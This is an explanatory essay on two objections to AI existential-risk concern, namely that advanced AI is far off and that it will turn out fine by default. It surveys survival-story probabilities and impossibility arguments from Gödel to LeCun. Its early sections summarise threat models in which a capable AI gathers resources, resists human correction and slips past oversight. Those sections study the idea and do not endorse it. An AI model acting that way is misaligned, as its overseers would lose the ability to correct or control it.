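# Two objections to concern about AI catastrophe: that advanced AI is far off, and that it will turn out fine

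## What is the worry, and which part of it does each camp reject?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will drive humanity extinct or permanently take away its control over its future. Either outcome is an *existential catastrophe*. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about a machine able to improve its own intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book about the danger, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. The wider public argument dates mostly from 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the risk.

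*Risk advocates* are people who think such a catastrophe is likely enough to need special effort now. Those who disagree mostly give one of two reasons. Some think that AI capable of causing a catastrophe is impossible or at least decades away (the *far-off view*). Others accept that very capable AI may come, perhaps soon, but expect ordinary engineering, incentives and institutions to keep it harmless without special effort (the *fine-by-default view*).

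These doubts bear on different parts of one argument. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the case for worry to two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

We will call these the capability premise and the destruction premise. Together they entail that AI will destroy humanity, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject at least one of them. The camp that thinks advanced AI is far off rejects the capability premise, and the camp that thinks it will turn out fine rejects the destruction premise.

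Cappelen and colleagues use "extremely powerful" to mean capable of threatening human survival, which is different from being smarter than people. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though each survey and forecast defines it in its own way. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best people at nearly all such work. Millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy might be dangerous enough to threaten human survival, so a proof that superintelligence is impossible would not by itself refute the capability premise.

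"Destroy" also has a technical meaning here. Cappelen and colleagues use it to cover extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. Their definition excludes a world in which AI holds political power but lets people run their private lives, which many risk advocates would also call a catastrophe. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) are narrower still, counting only extinction in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Two people with the same expectations about the future can therefore give different figures for *p(doom)*, their own probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, because they define catastrophe differently.

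*AI Survival Stories* uses a time frame of a few thousand years, so someone who expects AGI in 2090 accepts its capability premise. She rejects only the narrower claim that AI will become extremely powerful within the next few decades. Cappelen and colleagues make this point about two familiar sceptical arguments, that larger language models will not learn to plan and that human-written training data will run out. Both, they suggest, may tell us more about the next few decades than about the next few thousand years. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers that extremely powerful AI will never arrive because it will not arrive soon, but it doesn't answer someone who only wants to know whether the problem is urgent.

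### Why the destruction premise has any appeal

A company might build a machine hostile to its makers partly because of how developers make these systems. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it on enormous quantities of text. At each point the network assigns probabilities to the next word or piece of a word, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the one that actually comes next slightly more probable. After trillions of these corrections, the model continues text very well and has acquired much of the knowledge and reasoning needed to do so. Developers then train it with rewards. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers adjust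 the weights to favor answers of that sort. In mathematics and programming, the reward can instead come from an automatic check of whether the answer is correct or the program passes its tests.

Developers reinforce behaviour that scores well. They do not write a goal into the system and verify that it is there, so whatever aims it ends up with are a by-product of training. *Alignment* is the task of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend.

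Risk advocates think that this task could go badly wrong. As Swoboda and colleagues summarize their reasoning, it is hard to say exactly what we want (King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and this included his food). Advocates also argue that almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to keep itself running and to gather resources, a claim known as instrumental convergence. If people then tried to correct a mistake, a system better than they are at planning and persuasion might resist. Misuse is a separate route to disaster, in which the AI does what its user wants but the user wants something harmful, such as a new pathogen. People who hold the fine-by-default view need an answer to both risks. One critic, Rory Svarc, objects that conflicting goals need not end in destruction, since states have conflicting goals and mostly coexist. Replying to critics, Cappelen and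 colleagues are sympathetic but doubt that people could deter a vastly more powerful AI as states deter one another.

### Four ways to survive

Most writing on the subject describes how AI might destroy humanity, and the natural response is to call the description speculative. Cappelen and colleagues turn the question round and ask how humanity might survive, in the hope of showing that the answers are speculative too. They find four main "survival stories":

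- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI arrives, and its goals give it no reason to destroy us.
- **Oversight.** Extremely powerful AI arrives, some of it with goals that would lead it to destroy us, and people reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems.

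The most ambitious version of the far-off view is that AI progress will hit a technical plateau. If it does, people will need to do very little to prevent extinction from AI, because no one will be able to build a system capable of causing it.

A ban would also make the capability premise false, but people who rely on one belong to neither camp. They are risk advocates, because a ban would clearly take special effort. Governments would have to become convinced of the danger and then strike an agreement that each of them could profit by breaking. They would have to enforce it, perhaps by controlling the specialised chips used to train large models, and on the time frame of *AI Survival Stories* they would have to maintain it for thousands of years.

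Alignment and oversight are harder to assign to a camp, because each could come about with or without special effort. Humanity could survive an AI that was merely indifferent to people, such as one absorbed in obscure mathematics or one that left for space and didn't come back. Someone who expects ordinary training and commercial pressure to produce harmless systems holds the fine-by-default view, while someone who expects them only from a large, deliberate research programme is a hopeful risk advocate. The same goes for oversight, since any company might provide routine monitoring and an off switch unprompted, but reliable lie detectors for AI would take research that has yet to succeed.

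Something different saves us in each of the four stories, and the two camps disagree with risk advocates about whether anyone must make a special effort to bring it about.

Oversight looks especially weak over the long time frame. Cappelen and colleagues argue that safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and that small risks accumulate. If oversight has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing fatally each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one such failure is about 3 percent over thirty years and 63 percent over a thousand. A defender of the fine-by-default view may reasonably reply that nobody today can settle the safety practices of the year 3000, and that we should plan for the shorter period.

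### Multiplying the barriers

If any one of the four barriers is enough, destruction requires all of them to fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare them to slices of Swiss cheese: harm gets through only where the holes line up. The probability of destruction is then a product:

The probability of AI catastrophe is P(technical plateau fails) × P(ban fails, given that the plateau failed) × P(alignment fails, given that both failed) × P(oversight fails, given that all three failed).

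The product is about 6 percent if each factor is 0.5 and about 66 percent if each is 0.9. The table gives the main cases that Cappelen and colleagues work through. The middle columns show the chance that each barrier *holds*, given that those to its left have failed.

| Estimator | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
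| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.61% |

Disagreements about individual steps compound, so the pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. (The paper mistakenly gives this as the ratio of their chances of survival, but 99.99 percent is only about three times 34 percent.) This partly explains how informed people can give values of p(doom) that are orders of magnitude apart without disagreeing wildly about any single step.

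Cappelen and colleagues also use the product to challenge optimists. If you give the two plateaus together an 80 percent chance, that leaves a 20 percent chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the risk of destruction under 5 percent, you would then need to be more than 75 percent confident that alignment or oversight will work. They think the difficulties facing each story rule out the estimates in the strong optimist's row, and that more moderate estimates imply a risk of at least 5 percent.

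Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, so their product is only as good as the guesses that go into it. A doubter who is certain that extremely powerful AI is coming, 95 percent confident that it will be harmless by default, and 90 percent confident that people would catch the problem if it weren't should put the risk at half a percent. The calculation shows her which belief does most to lower her estimate, and she can then ask whether her confidence in it is justified. But the calculation can't establish that 95 percent is too high, which would take arguments about alignment.

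The formula doesn't assume that the barriers are independent, because each factor after the first is conditional on earlier failures. In practice, people may be tempted to estimate each barrier's chance of failure on its own and multiply the results, which can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose you give the strong optimist and the pessimist an even chance of being right. Each barrier, taken alone, then has a 50 percent chance of failing, and multiplying the four chances gives about 6 percent. But all four fail with probability 0.6561 if the pessimist is right and 0.0001 if the optimist is right, which averages to about 33 percent.

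There are good reasons to expect this sort of dependence. Cappelen and colleagues concede that their challenges to alignment and to oversight overlap, because an AI in strategic conflict with people is both badly aligned and hard to supervise, and because both barriers rely on the same fallible engineers and regulators. Competition between developers makes a ban difficult and presumably also leaves less time for testing. But the failure of one barrier can also make another more likely to succeed, since a frightening accident with a badly aligned system might bring about a ban.

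The calculation may also leave out ways to survive beyond its four stories, as the philosopher Leonard Dung points out. For instance, there might be many superhuman AI systems, with the well-aligned ones holding the others in check. If so, the product is only an upper bound on the risk. In their replies, Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that the product overstates the risk by much, because they think their list covers most of the plausible ways to survive.

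### Other ways of sorting the doubters

A forum post, *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), divides experts by how alarmed they are rather than by which premises they accept. Its three camps are "doomers", "worriers" and "dismissers". Doomers think catastrophe is almost certain, usually because they believe that intelligence has some core ingredient which humans have and chimpanzees lack. The post's author calls this division very oversimplified. It is useful for describing the disagreement but less useful for resolving it, because a person who thinks AGI is a century off and a person who expects friendly AGI next year would presumably both count as dismissers, even though no single piece of evidence would change both their minds.

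*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, another informal post, sorts by argument and is much finer. It has five groups:

- "Fizzlers" think that superintelligence isn't coming. Among them are "when-skeptics", who think it very far away.
- "How-skeptics" think that a superintelligence could not take over or destroy the world.
- "Why-skeptics" think that it would not want to.
- "Solvabilists" think that people will solve the problem in time.
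- "Anthropociders" think that a takeover by AI would be a good thing.

Most fizzlers hold the far-off view, although the group also includes people who expect some other disaster to end civilisation first. Why-skeptics mostly hold the fine-by-default view. How-skeptics are harder to classify. If "extremely powerful" simply means able to threaten human survival, they deny the capability premise. But they grant that machines far cleverer than people may arrive and deny that disaster would follow, which puts them closer to the fine-by-default view. Some solvabilists expect alignment to be easy, while others expect people to keep up by raising human intelligence through genetic or neurological means, which would take too much deliberate effort to count as fine by default. Anthropociders accept both premises and dispute only that the outcome is bad.

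The *Taxonomy* also points out, as cruder schemes do not, that weak versions of several doubts can add up. Someone who thinks AI is probably some way off, probably fairly benign and probably fixable may have a low p(doom) without holding any of these views firmly. The *Taxonomy* adds that many sceptics nonetheless rest their case on one clear position. Researchers have also asked experts directly, in surveys such as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

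### Objections that belong to neither camp

Two popular complaints challenge neither premise. The first is that talk of extinction is industry hype, since a company that calls its product dangerously powerful attracts investors and perhaps regulation that suits it. The *Taxonomy* lists this among the fizzlers, along with the suspicion that alignment researchers want funding. The complaint is a reason to discount what interested parties say, but it doesn't settle whether a machine could or would cause a catastrophe, because a self-serving claim can still be true.

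The other complaint is that worry about future catastrophe distracts from harms that AI does now, such as misinformation, biased decisions and invasions of privacy. An editorial in *Nature* made this case in 2023, and so did the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction of the argument, talk of existential risk distracts from today's real harms because it has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation, leads companies to frame public debate around future risks, and leads politicians to aim legislation at future systems.

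Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did rise to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its 2022 level, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. Executives are prominent in AI policy debates, but they were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Attention is also not always fixed, so concern about one danger doesn't have to reduce concern about another.

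They conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported". They allow that there could be some distraction, since time a safety team spends cleaning biased data is time it can't spend on takeover scenarios, and vice versa. The evidence is rather piecemeal, consisting of a handful of laws and corporate decisions along with search trends. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

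## Is there a reason why machines could never match or far exceed people?

The view that advanced AI is far off would be strongest if some law of logic or physics kept machines permanently below human ability. Philosophers, mathematicians and cognitive scientists have claimed to have found such a law.

There is a fairly strong presumption that machines could match or far exceed people. The brain is a physical organ that runs on about 20 watts, and evolution produced it by trial and error. Unless brains exploit something that engineers could never copy, it is hard to see why a machine couldn't do what they do, and harder still to see why human ability should be the maximum. Nerve cells typically fire no more than a few hundred times a second, while transistors switch billions of times a second. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts a mind that works like ours but much faster as one form of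 superintelligence. Developers can also copy a finished program onto thousands of machines, but nobody can copy a skilled engineer.

It doesn't follow that anyone will build such a machine. But given the presumption, an impossibility argument must identify an ability that brains have, that machines can't have, and that a machine would need in order to be dangerous.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms together with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic leaves some true arithmetical sentence unproved. He constructed a sentence, G, which in effect states that the system does not prove G. If the system proved G, it could also verify that proof by arithmetic and so prove that G is false, which would make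 it inconsistent. A consistent system therefore doesn't prove G, and since this is what G states, G is true.

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this result against machines in 1961, and the mathematician Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* and *Shadows of the Mind*. Roughly, it runs:

1. Suppose that some computer program captures everything a human mathematician can prove. The program is then equivalent to a formal system, F.
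2. If F is consistent, F cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So she can prove something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out the problem with step 3 in 1960. The mathematician can see that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, but F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that F is consistent. F is by hypothesis a program that captures her entire mathematical ability, so it would presumably be enormous, and nobody could verify its consistency by reading it. Excellent logicians have been wrong about far simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years on a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

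Penrose thinks that mathematicians are entitled to trust their own methods. Perhaps they are, but they could trust those methods without knowing that some vast program encodes them. Gödel himself concluded more cautiously that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical questions the mind can never settle, and most of us can accept the second possibility.

Alan Turing noticed another gap as early as 1947. Gödel's theorem limits systems that never contradict themselves, and Turing saw no reason why an intelligent machine should be infallible. A language model that attempts a proof makes mistakes and corrects some of them, much as a person does. The theorem does not limit what a fallible reasoner, human or machine, may come to believe.

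Even if the argument worked, it would mean that people could recognise the truth of certain peculiar sentences that a given machine could not. It is hard to see how this would stop the machine from designing a pathogen or breaking into a power station's network. Penrose proposes that human insight comes from physical processes in the brain that no computer can simulate. If he is right, digital computers have a limit, but engineers might still build a device that uses the same physics.

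A related argument concerns the difficulty of finding proofs. The general problem of discovering proofs is provably complex, so no program can solve it quickly in every case. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) presents this argument as hard to challenge on its own terms. But the general problem has infinitely many instances, and mathematicians only ever work on particular ones. The paper goes on to look at cases such as the Robbins problem, an algebraic question from the 1930s that an automated theorem prover settled in 1996. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, which took an average of about three hours of computing each. Mathematicians will need time to check so many solutions, and some of the proofs may fail. Even so, results like these make it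 unlikely that machines face an obstacle in mathematics that people don't.

### Know-how and the body

Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of the artificial intelligence of the 1960s and 1970s, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that intelligent behaviour rests mostly on know-how that people cannot put into words. A good driver doesn't consult a rule about when to brake. Writing such a rule would require further rules for recognising when it applies, and then rules for applying those. People escape this regress because they have bodies and needs, which make them care about some features of a situation and ignore the rest. Dreyfus thought computers had only explicit rules, and concluded that they would never acquire common sense.

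This was a very good criticism of the research of the time, which tried to write down the rules of thought. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, assumed that people could describe any feature of thinking precisely enough for a machine to reproduce it. In Mounk's interview *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, the writer Robert Wright remarks that engineers instead built capable systems without ever working out how people think.

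But the way they did so undermines Dreyfus's general conclusion. A neural network learns to recognise faces from examples, without being given rules for doing so, and its developers generally can't state what it has learned. In this respect, its skill resembles the tacit know-how that Dreyfus thought computers must lack. The computer running the network does follow explicit rules, but these are rules for multiplying and adding numbers. Similarly, a cyclist's nerve cells obey physical laws, but that doesn't mean the cyclist balances by consulting those laws.

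Dreyfus and his brother Stuart took neural networks seriously in the 1980s, but doubted that a network without a body and needs like ours would generalise from examples as we do. They may be right about some skills, since engineers have long found it easier to build machines that play chess than machines that clear a table. But their doubt is a prediction about how well one way of learning will work, not a proof that machines must fail. Engineers can give a machine cameras and hands if it needs them, and people already do a great deal of powerful work through a screen, including programming, finance and most of management.

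### Can a computer model a complex system?

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith defend a more sweeping claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). Their argument comes down to this:

1. Human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, namely the brain and the rest of the nervous system.
2. Nobody can model a system of this kind mathematically well enough to reproduce its behaviour.
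3. Computers can run only mathematical models.
4. So no computer will ever have human intelligence.

They distinguish complex systems from merely complicated ones. A complicated machine, such as a jet engine, has fixed parts that interact in fixed ways. A complex system exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on its history and keeps changing how its own parts interact. Its past behavior is therefore not a representative sample of what it will do next, and a model that fits last year's data may fail this year. The difficulty of forecasting economies gives step 2 some plausibility.

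The conclusion follows only if a machine must model humans to match their abilities. For many abilities this is false. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any grandmaster by playing against itself, without a model of a grandmaster's brain. Evolution also produced the human brain without a mathematical model of it.

Landgrebe and Smith could answer that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, whereas a conversation or a battle is a complex system that a machine would have to model to take part. This is a better argument, but it would also imply that doctors and generals can't do their jobs, since they can't exactly model the complex systems they deal with either. They get by on rough predictions that they revise as they go, and a machine would outdo them if its rough predictions were better. The book also argues that machines will not master human language, but language models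 have since become so good at conversation that this claim is defensible only under a very demanding definition of mastery.

Machines do face a limit on prediction. No machine will forecast the weather or a country's politics in detail years ahead, because small errors in its information will grow until they make the forecast useless. This rules out a superintelligence that can foresee everything, but people face the same limit.

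### A proof that learning is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, published in 2024 by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her co-authors, contains what looks like a much tighter argument. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has better resources than any real company. She can use any method of machine learning and draw as many examples as she likes from flawless data on human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something that a person might do in it. Her task is to find a program of limited size that behaves in a human-like way in new situations. The program only has to do slightly better than chance.

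Their "Ingenia Theorem" is that no tractable method can perform this task. A method is usually called tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size 300, a laptop can quickly run a method that takes 300³ steps, or 27 million, but a method that takes 2³⁰⁰ steps needs more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The proof works by reduction. Van Rooij and her co-authors show that anyone with a tractable way to do Dr Ingenia's task could also solve, quickly and with high probability, every problem in a large class called NP. This class includes many scheduling and routing problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. Almost all computer scientists believe that no such method exists. If they are right, Dr Ingenia has no tractable way to do the task.

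The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the distribution of situations and behaviours. To illustrate the problem, suppose that every example in a data set pairs a message with its encrypted version. A short program, the encryption program with its secret key, gets every example right, but a learner would have to break the code to find that program from the examples. A method that had to succeed on *every* data set with a short program behind it would therefore face some hopeless cases, so it is unsurprising that no tractable method can do it. To draw a conclusion about human behaviour, one would need a reason to think that data about people resemble the hopeless cases.

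He supports this by arguing that the same reasoning would show image labelling to be intractable too. But in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to label photographs well, so there must be a mistake somewhere in the combination of the theorem's claim, its formalization and its proof.

Guerzhoy sees two main obstacles to repairing the argument. A repaired proof would need a definition of "human-like" precise enough for us to work out what human-like data are like. It would also have to account for each learning system's built-in tendency to favor some patterns over others, which is what allows a network to learn photographs and not ciphers. Restricting the theorem to some subset of the data doesn't obviously help, since one would then have to define the subset. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that a repair is possible. He also doesn't show that learning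 human-like cognition is feasible, so his reply leaves that question to be settled by experiment.

Even a repaired theorem might not address what makes AI dangerous. Dr Ingenia has to reproduce human behaviour, whereas AI developers increasingly reward a system for getting the right answer by any method. A machine could be very bad at imitating a person and still be much better than people at finding flaws in software.

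### Understanding is a separate question

The best-known philosophical argument about AI places no limit on how well machines can perform. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes and copies out the answers the rulebook prescribes, which a native speaker would find perfectly sensible. He doesn't understand a word of them, but he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

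Critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and that he still wouldn't understand. Philosophers have argued about this for more than four decades, but concern about catastrophe doesn't depend on who is right. Searle grants that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, and disputes only whether it understands Chinese. If the questions were about how to make a virus more contagious, the answers would be just as useful to a terrorist whether or not the room understood them.

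The capability premise doesn't require machines to be conscious, either. A chess program tries to win in the sense that it picks moves that lead to winning, and its lack of any desire to win doesn't help its opponent. Whether a machine feels anything matters a great deal to how we should treat it, but not to whether the premise is true. Wright thinks today's systems perform the core cognitive functions of the human mind. Searle could have agreed with him about this and still denied that the systems understand.

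Someone might object that a machine that understands nothing must eventually fail, when it meets a case its rules don't cover. That may be true, but the lack of understanding will then show up in the machine's performance, and we can test for it without settling what understanding is. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, a commentator's essay, makes a similar point against risk advocates. It criticizes them for comparing people to gorillas at the mercy of a cleverer species without specifying which abilities would give a machine that kind of power. It is reasonable to ask for this, and anyone who does has accepted that the argument is about what machines can do.

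### Pinker and Alexander on whether intelligence is one quantity

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects instead that the idea of a machine "far more intelligent" than people rests on a confusion about intelligence.

Pinker has been making this case for years. He expressed scepticism about AI doom in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and in 2022 he argued over it with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Aaronson recalls that Pinker was more impressed by the blunders of GPT-3, then a leading language model, while Aaronson was more impressed by its abilities. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, was also more impressed by its abilities.

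On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined on 26 September in an essay for the magazine *Quillette*, *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, because he said debates with an audience vote reward zingers. He offered four written arguments instead. Alexander soon answered them in his own open letter, and on 23 November Pinker published a much longer reply in *Quillette*, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. The two also disagree about whether intelligence brings a drive to dominate, but that question concerns machines' motives rather than the limits of their abilities.

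Alexander quotes Pinker as arguing that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is "good at solving some problems but not others", and that it is limited by what it can learn about the world through observation and experiment. Pinker says believers in doom instead treat intelligence as "a quantity of power", which they extrapolate from animals to dull people, clever people, and finally a superintelligence that knows everything.

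A blog post sympathetic to Pinker, *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022), connects this way of thinking with his research on verbs. Pinker has long argued that English speakers use one mechanism to add "-ed" to regular verbs and another to recall irregular forms such as "went". If the whole mind is made up of separate mechanisms like these, asking for more intelligence in general is a little like asking for more of whatever makes a toolbox useful. The technology writer Kevin Kelly makes the same point about animals in a passage quoted by The New Atlantis. He thinks that if intelligence were one quantity, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla on a single line, and that no one has found such a line.

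Alexander begins his reply with the common-sense point that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and GPT-9 will presumably be more intelligent than GPT-6. Progress will level off eventually, but he sees no good reason to think it will do so just below human level. He also accuses Pinker of repeatedly underestimating the next model, though a poor forecasting record wouldn't show that the philosophical argument is wrong.

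He then argues that intelligence behaves more like one quantity than Pinker allows. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this with a single factor, *g*. Alexander cites studies that find something similar in rats, primates and birds. For AI, he cites Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, who compared many language models on standard tests, or benchmarks. By his account, a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in the models' scores. This means that one well-chosen number for each model would predict most of the differences between them, on subjects as far apart as grammar and software engineering. The research organization Epoch AI publishes a score of roughly this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

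This evidence is good, but it doesn't show that intelligence is one thing. Among children aged four to sixteen, reading ability, running speed and shoe size all rise together because the older children are ahead on all three. A single factor would explain most of the variation, even though reading and running are different abilities. Language models differ in much the same way, since the newer ones are mostly larger and have had more training. Separate abilities that all improved each year would therefore produce Alexander's 80 percent too. The figure also covers only what the benchmarks test, and researchers tend to build benchmarks for tasks that are easy to set and score.

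For Alexander's argument, though, it hardly matters whether there is one ability or a hundred, provided that the same process keeps improving all of them. His favorite illustration is *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a 2017 spoof by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues that "proves" no machine could ever be larger than a person. The paper argues that size isn't one quantity, since some people are tall and thin while others are short and fat, and a snake can be very long without being high, so it is naive to call anything bigger than a human being. But a cruise ship is bigger than a human being. As Alexander explains the joke, a word can be vague in close cases and perfectly clear in extreme ones.

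Pinker was unmoved. In her satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), the writer Hollis Robbins awards points to both men and credits Pinker's November essay with "calling intelligence a mechanism, not an elixir". She also has Rand ask Alexander what a smarter machine would be smarter at, which is the central question in the dispute.

### Does "not one quantity" imply a ceiling?

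Suppose Pinker is right that intelligence consists of many separate abilities. We can then score a person and a machine on each ability. If the machine scores higher on some and lower on others, there may be no fact about which of the two is more intelligent. This is roughly the situation now, and researchers call the pattern "spikiness".

But the machine exceeds the person in a clear sense if mᵢ is greater than hᵢ for every i. We don't need to add the scores up, or even measure them in the same units. There is no natural way to convert javelin metres into sprinting seconds, but a good decathlete will still beat most of us at all ten decathlon events.

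Pinker's argument would establish a ceiling only if there were some ability at which machines can't overtake people. The claim that there are many abilities doesn't even suggest this, since a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others may still be better than the brain at every problem the brain can solve. Alexander says much the same about spikiness. Machines may lag at some tasks for a long time, but if they keep improving, they should eventually pass us even at the tasks they are relatively bad at.

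A machine also doesn't have to beat people at everything to be dangerous. If intelligence is not one quantity but a set of separate abilities, a system might become superhuman at hacking or virology while remaining poor at comedy and childcare. That makes this view less reassuring than it may seem, because a machine's failures at some tasks would be weaker evidence of general weakness than if intelligence were a single quantity.

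Pinker's point about observation and experiment is harder to dismiss. A machine can't work out by thought alone whether a new drug damages the liver; somebody has to test it on animals and then on people, and wait. But human scientists have the same limit, and they differ greatly in how much they learn from the same evidence. Johannes Kepler, for example, worked out the shape of the planets' orbits from observations Tycho Brahe had already made.

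AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, supports both sides. It learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, so it depended on experiments, as Pinker would expect. It then predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins, most of which no laboratory had examined. A machine that learned more from each experiment than we do, and ran many experiments at once, could know far more than people without being anywhere near omniscient, and the argument for worry doesn't assume omniscience. The need for experiments can still slow a machine down, and might do so a lot in fields such as medicine.

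Pinker's view also weakens a popular kind of forecast. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay by another critic, criticises two examples. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared successive models to a preschooler, an elementary-school pupil and a clever high-school student, then extended the line to AGI by 2027. We can rank models without a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts, but we need such a scale to extend a straight line, and neither man has shown that intelligence has one. If abilities are also separate, rapid progress in one may be weak evidence of progress in the others.

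In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, the economist Robin Hanson takes the crux to be whether an AI that became superhuman in a few key areas could then learn most other jobs easily, or whether developers would have to work on each area separately. His analogy is a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics. Its best mathematicians might learn other hard jobs quickly, but the country wouldn't get rich by selling mathematical advice to the world. He bets that clever people mostly have better brain hardware rather than a few general tricks for learning. So even if AI soon made explosive progress in mathematics and programming, he would expect AI to take decades to spread through most of the economy.

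Hanson calls this a bet, and he prefers policies that don't depend on his being right. He doubts that skill in one area carries over quickly to another, but he doesn't claim there is any job machines could never learn. How quickly skill carries over depends on the methods developers use to train AI.

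## Why do some researchers say that today's methods will not get there, or not soon?

Today's methods of building AI might have a ceiling even if machines in general do not. The best-known critic of these methods is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He thinks language models are a poor starting point for human-level AI, and that Silicon Valley is spending its money on the wrong kind of machine. But he doesn't deny that machines could reach human level. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reports that his new company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build systems that might do so.

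### Do errors pile up?

Each word or piece of a word that a language model writes is called a *token*, and it depends on the tokens before it. LeCun thinks this makes long answers hopeless. His argument, in a thread that the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, is short:

1. At each token there is some probability e that the model strays from every correct answer.
2. An answer of n tokens is correct only if this never happens.
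3. So the probability of a correct answer is (1−e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

Suppose e is 1 percent and the answer is 500 tokens long, which is about a page. 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.0066, so the model gets less than 1 percent of such answers right. LeCun accepts that better training can make e smaller, but says it can't eliminate the problem. PPC Land reports that he called models of this type "doomed" in his seminar slides.

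The algebra is correct, so any mistake must lie in the assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. The usual reply is that the third assumption is false, because models often go back and correct a wrong line. If a model corrects nine errors in ten, only one token in a thousand does lasting damage, and the chance that a 500-token output has no lasting error is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent.

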